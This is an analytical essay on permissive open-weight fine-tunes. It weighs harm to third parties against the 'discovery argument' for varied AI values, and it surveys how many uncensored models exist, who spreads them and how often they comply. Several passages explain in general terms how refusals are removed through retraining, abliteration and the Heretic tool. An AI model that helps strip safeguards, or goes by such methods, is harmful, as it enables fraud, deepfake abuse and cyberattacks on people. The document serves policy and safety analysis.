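# Harm from permissive open-weight fine-tunes as a cost of experimenting with AI values

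## What permissive fine-tunes are and why people make them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published such models. Users can change how these models behave and share the changed copies, which are called fine-tunes. A fine-tune is permissive if it does or says things that the original developer trained the model to refuse.

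Thousands of permissive fine-tunes are in circulation. People use them for fiction and security research, and also for scams and fake sexual pictures of real people. Some defenders see permissive fine-tunes as experiments. Their discovery argument is that the use and imitation of many competing variants reveal which values people want AI systems to have. Some of the people harmed by these experiments never agreed to take part.

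### Weights, fine-tunes and adapters

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A developer sets the weights in two broad stages. During pretraining, software adjusts them repeatedly until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer then trains it on examples of instructions with suitable replies, and often on ratings of its own replies. This later training gives the model its conversational manner, part of its outlook, and its refusals, which are replies that decline a request. Alignment is developers' term for fitting a model's behaviour to chosen standards.

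According to IBM's *What is LLM alignment?*, aligned behaviour that comes only from later training can be "shallow and brittle" compared with what the model learned in pretraining. Changing it also takes little computing power. Eric Hartford, a developer who modifies language models and releases them for free, said retraining one small model took about 26 hours on a rented machine with four graphics processors, or roughly a hundred processor-hours. Meta had used about 82,000 processor-hours to pretrain the model it was based on.

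A full fine-tune rewrites all the weights and produces a file as large as the original. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small add-on file that steers a large model towards a particular subject, style or behaviour without changing the original weights. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W, the adapter holds two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the software runs the model with W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. Adapters are therefore quick to make and easy to share, which suits them to narrow purposes such as a style of drawing, a fictional character or the face of one real person.

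### Removing refusals

Hartford removed refusals by retraining a model on example conversations that contained none. A newer method, abliteration, edits the weights directly. It grew out of a 2024 paper in which the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German software developer, wrote a free program called Heretic that automates the edit. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once required a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

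Removing refusals exposes what the underlying model could already do and adds no knowledge or skill, so the danger of a permissive fine-tune depends heavily on the open-weight model beneath it. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai published in August 2026, illustrates how capable these models can be. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that it produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts in tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions.

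A model still has opinions after its refusals are removed. In *Model is not uncensored*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user complained that a supposedly uncensored model still lectured about illegal drugs. The reply was that "uncensored" means only that the training examples contain no refusals, and that the base model keeps its own bias. Removing refusals is a separate operation from changing values, although people often use one word for both.

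### Hosts, redistributors and the problem of recall

A host is a site that stores and distributes models. Hugging Face is among the most popular. Ben Lazarine, a doctoral student at Indiana University, says that people who have trained a model for a language task post it there so that others can easily use it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the site held about 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026. Among more specialised hosts, Civitai is best known for image models and adapters, and Ollama for language models packaged to run on a personal computer. Much of the packaging is done by redistributors, accounts that convert other people's models into formats that are easier to run, often by compressing them to fit on ordinary hardware. A redistributor may account for much of a model's spread without having changed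 its behaviour.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can change it, cut off an abusive user or withdraw it altogether. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. The copy runs without an internet connection, sends nothing back to the developer, and keeps working after the host deletes the model's page. By then, other accounts may have posted copies elsewhere under other names.

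Copies of a file can stay online even when nobody disputes that it should be removed, as a malware case from November 2026 shows. A security researcher found five repositories on Hugging Face with a Windows trojan hidden in the model files. The largest campaign among them had advertised its two models as "uncensored". People had downloaded the five repositories 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled them, but a copy was still live on Ollama when Faisal wrote about the discovery. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese account of the dispute, 何 (2026) reports the view of Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, that whoever releases a model without safeguards loses control of it and that the potential benefits do not make up for the risk.

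### Three kinds of permissive fine-tune

A refusal-removed model has been altered to comply with nearly any request, with no other intended change to its values. People usually call such models "uncensored" or "abliterated". An early example is Hartford's WizardLM-Uncensored, an altered version of the chat model WizardLM. A Californian startup named Abliteration now makes such models commercially. It released a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards at the end of August 2026 and advertises AI that "doesn't say no" (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*).

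A value-changing fine-tune has a different outlook from the original model, such as different politics, religion, persona or sexual morality. For example, in February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the status of Taiwan. The original declined such questions or repeated the government's position.

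The third kind is the purpose-built abuse model, made or marketed for a harmful use. One version of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face was described as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning for attacks on other people's computers. Hugging Face took it down in early October 2026. This kind also includes image tools. Shakeel Hashim reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face hosted nudification tools aimed at a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians. These tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

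How far the discovery argument can justify the harm depends on which of these models cause it. Value-changing fine-tunes are the experiment with values. Purpose-built abuse models reveal little about what people want from AI in general, and if they caused most of the harm, hosts could in principle remove them without disrupting the experiment. Refusal-removed models offer no alternative values beyond obedience to the user, but people may use them as a starting point for building models with a new outlook. If most of the harm comes through refusal-removed models, it is much harder to separate from the benefit.

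Real models can be hard to sort into these categories. R1 1776 changed a model's politics largely by getting it to answer questions it used to refuse. With GLM-5.3, the difference between refusal-removed and purpose-built may be mostly a matter of labelling. After Hugging Face removed the version marketed for offensive use, the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions. Its maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but as Stokel-Walker points out, a model stripped of its safeguards was not necessarily designed for those purposes. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model branded for offensive cyberattacks and not others.

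### The makers' own reasons

The best-known early defence of permissive fine-tunes is Hartford's 2023 post *Uncensored Models*. Hartford concedes that a chatbot serving the general public should resist explaining how to build bombs, but objects to everything else that comes with such refusals. Many open models of the time had learned to converse from ChatGPT's output, so they inherited choices made at OpenAI. Hartford thought these choices followed American popular culture and law and leaned towards liberal and progressive politics. Hartford argues that there is no "one true correct alignment" and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other group should each have their own model.

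This is close to the discovery argument, but Hartford claims that a group is entitled to a model that suits it, whether or not anyone else learns something from the result.

Hartford links this to refusal removal through an idea he calls composable alignment. Each community would add its own layer of values to a shared foundation, which has to be a model that follows instructions and has no alignment yet. This is a reasonable account of what a builder needs, but it does less to justify giving the foundation to everyone, because a person who downloads WizardLM-Uncensored can use it as it is and never add a layer. Hartford had also filtered out "biased answers" along with refusals, and a reader commenting under the post wondered how anyone could identify biased answers without introducing a bias of their own.

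Hartford also appeals to ownership, arguing that a model on one's own computer should answer without objecting, just as a toaster or a knife does what its owner wants. The uses that Hartford lists are mostly private and lawful: novels with murderous characters, erotic role-play, and curiosity about how a bomb works. The argument is strong for these uses, since the output affects only the owner, but weaker when the output reaches other people. In those cases, Hartford says users bear the responsibility, as they do for "a knife, a car, or a lighter". The car example fits poorly, because most countries require drivers to hold a licence and insurance due to the risk of injuring others.

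Weidmann's defence of Heretic was more political. He called safety alignment "censorship" and said that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine." He told NPR that AI is comparable to a search engine and that criminal use is a consequence of models being tools. He objected to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, and feared that existing power would be locked in permanently if only the powerful had unrestricted models. He was also working to keep Heretic available in case hosts took abliterated models down. In his final post on the code-sharing site GitHub, quoted in the Free Press Journal (2026), he warned that AI could become the lens through which people see the world and urged them to shape that lens independently.

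A model that answers everything leaves each user to set their own standard, instead of replacing the one that a few companies chose with another. This addresses the worry about concentrated power, but it does not protect the people a user decides to harm.

Weidmann maintained that most of the demand for such models came from legitimate research. He may have been right, but this is hard to check because the models run on private machines, where developers cannot see what people ask them. Legitimate uses do exist. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls freely distributed models like these a "natural magnet for the bad guys" but reportedly accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that police might use one to simulate a possible terrorist attack.

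Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, has not taken either side. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker. He would like researchers to look for a middle course between models that the developer controls completely and models with almost every restriction removed, so that people could customise a model without removing all its safeguards. If that is feasible, Hartford's communities could have their own models without anyone first publishing one that will comply with any request.

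### Costs that fall on other people

Economists use the word externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the choice that produced it. Suppose a man downloads an image model, adds an adapter trained on photographs of a former classmate, and makes a sexual picture of her. She never used the model, and no one asked for her consent. He gets the picture he wanted and the adapter's maker gets another download, but she suffers a harm that the download count doesn't reflect.

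Benefits can spill over in the same way. If a developer notices that many people choose a variant that lectures them less, and changes its own chatbot to lecture less, millions of people who never used the variant benefit. The discovery argument is in effect a claim that permissive fine-tunes produce a large benefit of this kind.

The comparison should count only the marginal harm of a permissive fine-tune, which is the harm that would not have occurred without it, given the other tools available. NPR notes that people have also used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence and to generate child sexual abuse material. In the classmate's case, the marginal harm depends on whether the man could have made the same picture just as easily with another tool.

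## The discovery argument and what harm to third parties does to it

The discovery argument draws on two older defences of experiment, one about markets and one about ways of living.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture that appeared in English in 2002, argued that competition makes sense only where nobody knows the outcome beforehand, just as it would be absurd to hold a race if everyone already knew the winner. Nobody knows which goods people want, or who can supply them most cheaply, until sellers have tried, and others use the resulting prices to decide where to look next. A few people willing to experiment go first and the rest imitate them, so the process fails if the majority can stop those few. Ulrich Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, separates two claims in the usual case for competition, that it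 uses knowledge already scattered through society and that it creates new knowledge. Both have a counterpart in AI. Some people already know that they want a chatbot that shares their religion, while others learn that they like a blunt one only after trying it.

John Stuart Mill made a similar case for ways of life in *On Liberty* (1859). Because people are fallible, he wanted "different experiments of living", so that the worth of each way of life could be "proved practically". He thought that few people's experiments would improve on established practice, but that a society could get those few improvements only by leaving everyone free to experiment.

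### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI models, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody knows in advance which values in an AI model suit which users.
2. People find out by using models with different values.
3. Large developers will not offer many of these variants, but small communities can make them cheaply.
4. Other people can see which variants succeed, and can copy them.
5. What people learn in this way is worth more than the experiments cost.

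The conclusion is that communities should be free to make and share permissive fine-tunes.

The third premise has good support. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who keeps a model's weights private decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, whereas anyone who has the weights can decide differently. Changing the model's behaviour also costs little, as Hartford showed with 26 hours on a rented machine.

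The fourth is weaker. A company that runs its own chatbot can see what people ask and where they give up, but Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models generally have no such feedback or logs. Outsiders can see little more than how often people download a variant and which variants other makers copy.

Hayek held that nobody can verify the merits of competition in the cases where it matters, because checking would require already knowing what there was to find. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't. Defenders of permissive fine-tunes can therefore fairly decline to predict what the experiments will discover, but they should still say what the experiments have discovered so far.

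Harm to third parties threatens the fifth premise because it is a cost, and the fourth because it can make a harmful variant look like a success.

### Harm as a cost to subtract

Any estimate of the value of permissive fine-tunes has to subtract the harm they do to victims. Hayek conceded that discovery through competition has a "considerable" cost, but thought it unfair to judge a market against an ideal that nobody knows how to reach. Permissive fine-tunes should likewise be compared with the other available ways of making discoveries about AI values, such as surveys, settings that let users adjust a chatbot's manner, and fine-tunes that change a model's outlook while keeping its refusals to help with fraud. Anyone who leaves out harm that would happen anyway must also leave out discoveries that people would make anyway.

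Nobody learns anything useful from the humiliation of the classmate whose face ends up in a sexual picture, which makes her case different from the market losses a defender might cite in reply. Markets do hurt bystanders all the time. A weaver loses her living when somebody far away builds a better loom, although she has done nothing wrong. Hayek accepted losses of this sort as unavoidable because people learn from changes in pay that their work has become more or less important. The weaver learns from her falling income that other work would now pay better. Sparing the classmate would remove no such information, so it would not in itself make the discovery process work any worse.

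Mill's defence does not cover her case either. He wanted people to have free scope for experiments "short of injury to others" and to act on their opinions "at their own risk and peril". Conduct that affects other people falls within this freedom only if they consent. For Mill, harm to others gives society the right to consider whether interfering would do more good than leaving people alone, but it does not automatically justify a ban.

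The makers of permissive fine-tunes usually do not commit the harm themselves, so Mill's discussion of poisons is closer to their position. Mill wrote that it would be right to prohibit the manufacture and sale of poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Because poison also has innocent uses, he preferred a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. A model built for abuse is like a poison that people buy only for murder, while a model with its refusals removed is more like ordinary poison, since it has both innocent and harmful uses. But Mill's register would be hard to apply to such a model, because it relies on each buyer going through a seller, and anyone who has downloaded the model can pass it to someone else directly.

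Subtracting harms from benefits also assumes that many small gains can make up for a grave injury to one person. Most people would reject this for child sexual abuse material, no matter how many users end up with a chatbot they prefer. Mill treated utility as the final test in ethics but also held that society should regard certain interests as rights. For harms that violate such rights, a favourable total is not enough, and it matters a great deal whether hosts can remove the models responsible and leave the others.

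### Harm as a flaw in the signal

Download counts don't measure harm to victims, so a model may rise in the rankings because it is unusually good at making sexual pictures of real women, and other makers may then copy it. This is worse than harm that merely goes uncompensated, because it also misleads the discovery process. People draw the wrong lesson from the ranking and base the next round of experiments on it.

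Suppose 9,000 people download model A, all to write fiction. Another 10,000 download model B, including 3,000 who intend to harass someone. Model B ranks higher, though model A would lead by 2,000 if the count included only people who meant no harm. The host's page shows only the totals.

Mill's phrase about risk and peril helps explain the problem. A person's satisfaction with a way of life is evidence of its worth partly because that person also lives with its drawbacks. When the drawbacks fall on somebody else, the person's satisfaction is much weaker evidence.

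Download counts are a weak signal even when nobody is harmed. Buyers in Hayek's markets give up money, so their purchases are some evidence of how much they want a thing. Downloading is usually free, and a download made out of idle curiosity counts as much as one made out of pressing need. Counts for refusal-removed models are especially hard to interpret. A novelist tired of lectures and a fraudster who wants a convincing email may download the same file, so a high count shows that people dislike refusals but not which ones.

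The best reply is that ordinary markets also leave out harm to third parties. The price of a factory's goods need not reflect the smoke its neighbours breathe, yet people still learn a great deal from market competition because the law limits how firms may compete. Mill thought it legitimate in principle for the public to control the adulteration of goods. A rule against putting chalk in flour, for example, makes flour sales a better guide to quality. Competition as Hayek described it also depended on private property and the rule of law. On this view, if harm to third parties distorts what competition reveals, that is a reason to add rules while keeping the competition.

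That is true of markets with enforceable rules, but permissive fine-tunes are harder to police than goods like flour that an inspector can test, because nobody can watch what a downloaded model does on a private computer. Rules can still work when the harmful purpose is visible in a model's name, description or training images. If a host removes an adapter trained on photographs of a private individual, the adapter's downloads no longer count in the ranking.

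Developers can also choose which fine-tunes to learn from. A company deciding whether its chatbot lectures too much can study the models that novelists favour and ignore nudification tools. The distortion is therefore a smaller problem for value-changing fine-tunes, whose outlook is often easy to see, than for refusal-removed ones. It weakens the fourth premise without refuting it, and it makes popularity alone poor evidence of a discovery about values.

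### Measuring the harm that open models add

Kapoor and colleagues designed a framework for estimating the marginal risk of deliberate misuse, comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. They thought disputes about open models were so contentious partly because researchers were analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions. They applied the framework's six steps to fake sexual images of real people.

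1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here the offenders are mostly individuals or online groups who target people they know or public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates the removal of known ones.
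4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They do: people can fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and using the result takes much less skill than Photoshop. Users can also get round an open model's safeguards easily.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible, because many run on a phone or laptop. Acting against models tailored to this abuse is both feasible and warranted.
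6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For instance, people will go on misusing models that are already out, even if later ones have strong safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from these images was considerable. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They made this judgement in February 2024, when they knew of no case in which malicious users had automated such searches with an open model. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can write working browser exploits, so the risk needs to be reassessed.

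They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. This did not make the six wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

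Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, or to count what society loses if a developer withholds a model.

### Which tools to compare with

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. OpenAI used this approach for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Because the company could do little about misuse after release, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the model with others already available, including the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Most criticism of the approach concerns this choice of baseline.

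One problem is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a host accepts any model that adds no more than 5% to the harm possible with existing tools. Twenty such models could raise the possible harm to about 2.65 times its starting level, even if every decision follows the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth and calls the practice a "slippery slope" for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make almost any increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps.

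The alternative is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between measuring a model's risk against the most dangerous models already available and measuring it against a world that has, say, only the technology of 2023. It recommends that developers disclose which baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that a moving baseline can allow "risk creep" but notes that a fixed one could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

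The existence of another dangerous tool also doesn't prove that a new one adds no harm. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined AI companies that reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. They argue that misuse would stay at the same level only if offenders knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. In the classmate's case, the man would have to know of another image tool and be able to run it. He could also gain from using two models if he made the picture with one and wrote a blackmail message with the other.

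Near-identical models raise a further difficulty, which Williams and colleagues illustrate with asbestos. A worker has jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without working at that mine. The same reasoning would excuse each of a hundred interchangeable models with refusals removed, even if together they caused serious harm, because a user who lost one could switch to another.

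The right baseline therefore depends on the decision. Deleting one of a hundred copies may prevent almost no harm. To judge permissive fine-tunes as a class, we should compare them with every tool outside the class as it exists now, such as unmodified open models, closed chatbots and photo editors. A nudification website belongs in that comparison only if it does not run on a permissive fine-tune. Because users can make their own fine-tunes with a freely available program like Heretic, removing shared copies would prevent less harm than eliminating permissive fine-tunes altogether.

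*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that one comparison on release day does not settle how much harm a release could cause later, partly because further fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented, and they assume a common unit for harm and benefit, which nobody has. Suppose people use permissive fine-tunes to cause 1,000 units of harm, 70% of which would have happened anyway with other tools. The marginal harm is then 300 units. Suppose the fine-tunes also lead to discoveries worth 200 units that nobody would have made otherwise. Taken as a single class, the fine-tunes do 100 units more marginal harm than good.

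Now suppose that one recognisable subgroup, such as adapters that make fake nude images of named people, causes 80% of the marginal harm and provides only 5 units of the benefit.

| | Marginal harm | Discovery benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All permissive fine-tunes | 300 | 200 | −100 |
| The harmful subgroup | 240 | 5 | −235 |
| All the others | 60 | 195 | +135 |

Removing the subgroup leaves a benefit of 195 and a harm of 60, for a net gain of 135. A total ban would bring the result only to zero, so removing the subgroup is better than banning everything or allowing everything.

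The conclusion about the undivided class is sensitive to the 70% figure. If 80% of the harm would have happened anyway, the class's harm and benefit would be equal, at 200 each. The case for removing the subgroup is more robust. If removing part of the subgroup reduces its harm and benefit in the same proportion, hosts need to remove only about 43% of it for the remaining fine-tunes to do more good than harm.

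Clumsy enforcement could still make a total ban the better choice. If hosts remove only half the subgroup and mistakenly remove half of everything else, halving the harm and benefit in each group, 150 of harm and 100 of benefit remain. Distortion of the signal could also change the figures. If makers have been copying abusive models because they are popular, 200 overstates the benefit, and removing the subgroup may raise the value of what people learn from the rest.

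### When harm would defeat the argument

Harm to third parties would defeat the discovery argument if three conditions held together.

The first condition is that the marginal harm exceeds the marginal discovery benefit. This comparison excludes harm that would happen anyway and discoveries that could be made by other means. Neither a large number of victims nor a large number of downloads is enough to settle whether the condition holds.

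The second is that nobody can separate the harmful variants from the rest. If hosts can recognise and remove them with only a modest burden on everyone else, the harm justifies removing those variants but not ending the experiment. Models with their refusals removed are the hard case, since the same file may serve both novelists and fraudsters.

The third is that no other remedy has smaller drawbacks than giving up the variety. One possible remedy is to make the responsible people pay, through taxes or liability. Another is to stop the harm at a later stage. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for defences outside the model, such as social media platforms moderating content and security companies fixing software vulnerabilities. These defences work better against some harms than others. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message before anyone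 reads it, but a platform often removes a sexual deepfake only after the victim's colleagues or classmates have seen it.

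## Uncensored language models: how many there are, who spreads them and what they are used for

Uncensored language models are a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face, but their number is growing, and a few accounts make most of the copies. In tests, they usually comply with harmful requests. Researchers know much less about how often people make such requests, because they can count files and downloads but hardly ever see conversations.

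### How many there are

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for text-generating models whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". The search found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. This total may include models that still refuse harmful requests, because "roleplay" was also a search term. It also counts every repackaged copy as a separate model.

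A keyword search misses uncensored models whose makers do not describe them as uncensored. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, therefore looked at what each model was derived from. If a model's page lists an uncensored parent, or a training dataset full of toxic text, the model is probably uncensored too. They mapped how 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets derived from one another. They then trained a neural network on 1,218 models labelled uncensored and 1,218 labelled safe, to label the rest from each model's description and those of its relatives. Using data up to July 2025, it marked 11,598 models as uncensored. It was right about 99% of the time on models with known labels, compared with 74% for keyword matching. However, the known labels came from developers' descriptions, and most of the 17,104 candidates were found by keyword search.

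Lin and colleagues also used a very wide definition, which covers models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, with nearly 20 million downloads. Seven releases by Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of all the downloads in the study, but they are not permissive fine-tunes, because nobody had altered them to remove refusals. The list also includes Perplexity's R1 1776, the model that answers questions about Taiwan.

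10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), counted original uncensored models separately from copies. It searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest dated from January 2024 to early March 2026 and included 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges, which blend two or more models into one. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

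These totals are small compared with Hugging Face as a whole. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the site at the end of February 2026, so the originals, copies and merges that 10a Labs found made up less than half of one per cent. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

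The numbers are rising quickly, though. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, according to NPR, compared with about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs attributes much of the recent growth to Heretic, Weidmann's program for removing refusals. Producers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. A little over half of the later models were made with Heretic. The other roughly 150 a month are still well above the earlier average, so the tool explains only part of the rise.

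### Whether they comply

A model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 prompts, which an AI model had drafted and Sokhansanj had revised. GPT-5 judged the answers, and on a sample of 300 it almost always agreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied. The unmodified models complied, fully or in part, with 19.2% of the requests on average. The modified ones complied with 80.0%. (10a Labs cites 74.1%, apparently from a preprint of the same study.)

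Nearly half of the "unsafe" prompts concern Chinese regulations. One asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another for a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Many people would say a model should answer both, so part of the rise in compliance from 19% to 80% counts as a benefit under the discovery argument. But compliance also rose from almost nothing to more than 75% on prompts that asked for harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack on elderly people. It rose least on prompts that asked for racist or sexist material, perhaps because the makers of these models care less about permitting bias.

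Sokhansanj did not test the unmodified originals of most of the 20 modified models, so other differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap in their averages. Lin and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving 55 harmful prompts to a sample of uncensored models and to the models they were made from. Abliterated models answered 68% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 12.5% for their originals. Models retrained on uncensored data answered 78%, compared with 21% for their originals. Compressed copies of uncensored models behaved much like the uncompressed versions.

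These tests measure whether a model complies more than how well it does the task. A small model may comply with a request for malware but produce code that doesn't run. Sokhansanj found no systematic link between a model's size and its compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion. For harm that depends on ability, such as hacking, a compliance rate is therefore of little use without a separate test of what the model can do. The rate matters more for harm that requires only fluent prose, such as a threatening message.

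### Who makes them and who copies them

Making uncensored models is mostly a hobby for individuals. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one model. It also found at least 1,011 redistributors, but only 24% of producers were also redistributors. Redistributors generally use publicly available models, with no visible arrangement with the producers.

Copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts, mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov, made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and mradermacher alone made 36%. A self-described team runs the mradermacher account and takes requests from the public on a page with about 3,000 discussions. Triangle104 seems to have used keywords to pick out uncensored models. RichardErkhov's uncensored copies were incidental, making up 364 of the account's more than 26,000 models.

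Each original uncensored model has about 2.4 copies on average. 10a Labs calls redistribution the "persistence layer" because copies can remain online after the original page is gone. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals that huihui-ai published, more than nine per model. Everyone else's models averaged about two copies, and some may have none. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five sites other than Hugging Face, mainly the Chinese platforms OpenCSG and ModelScope.

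10a Labs concludes that redistribution is the narrowest point in the supply chain, where action against a few accounts would have the largest effect. This is true of the copies that exist now, but the effect may not last long after a host acts. If the large redistributors stopped, others could take over, because compressing a model requires no special skill and Hugging Face itself offers a free service that does it.

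Downloads are also concentrated, with five accounts supplying 60.6% and twenty supplying 85.8% in Sokhansanj's data. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models account for only 10.1% of downloads, and infers that people mainly want full-size models to alter further. But in the same study, mradermacher, an account that specialises in compressed copies, had 21.5% of all downloads. The study treated any repository without a label for numerical precision as uncompressed, which probably explains the discrepancy. Most of the demand may well come from people who just want to run a model at home.

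Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin models and wrote *Uncensored Models*. The company reported that the model refused 2.2% of requests. Redistributors made 73 copies of it, and 10a Labs found 77 programs on GitHub that use either the model or Venice.ai's paid service. Venice.ai also sells access to a model altered with Heretic, alongside mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

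### What files and downloads can show about harm

Download counts are the closest thing to a public measure of use, but they are unreliable. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Hugging Face, studied the site's internal download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that automated software inflates the figures. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, use one small model in their automated tests, and each round of tests adds to its download count. To correct for this, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. More than half of the 1.88 million models on the site had fewer than that.

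If uncensored models follow the same pattern, thousands of them have hardly been used by anyone but their makers. Download counts can also understate use, because the operator of a website may download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from Ollama and copies that people pass to one another.

Measuring harm would require knowing how many users hurt somebody, how badly, and whether they would have done the same with another tool, so even a perfect count of users would not be enough.

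Harm also need not grow in step with the number of files. After the first few good uncensored versions of a model, another near-identical one gives a fraudster almost nothing new, so the jump from 89 to 338 originals a month might add very little harm. The first uncensored version of a much more capable model could add a lot, as with GLM-5.3, which produced working browser exploits.

Counts are better evidence of availability. They show how easy it is to obtain an uncensored model, how quickly producers adopt a new tool, and which accounts a host would have to act against to restrict supply.

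### What makers advertise and developers build

Makers' descriptions of their models give some idea of the demand. Lin and colleagues searched these descriptions for keywords linked to ten uses and found at least one use for 97% of the uncensored models they studied. Many models had more than one.

| Advertised use | Models | Share of the 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 43.6% |
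| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 29.7% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 20.8% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20.4% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7.2% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7.0% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 3.6% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3.4% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2.1% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2.0% |

Lin and colleagues call all ten uses malicious, which is too broad a label for judging harm to third parties. An adult who writes erotic fiction with a chatbot normally affects nobody else, nor does someone who asks about anatomy. Offensive cybersecurity models could help criminals or security professionals. On these figures, the most common specific purpose is sexual entertainment. Models advertised for attacking computers are a small minority, although a model for "general uncensored content" could also be used for attacks.

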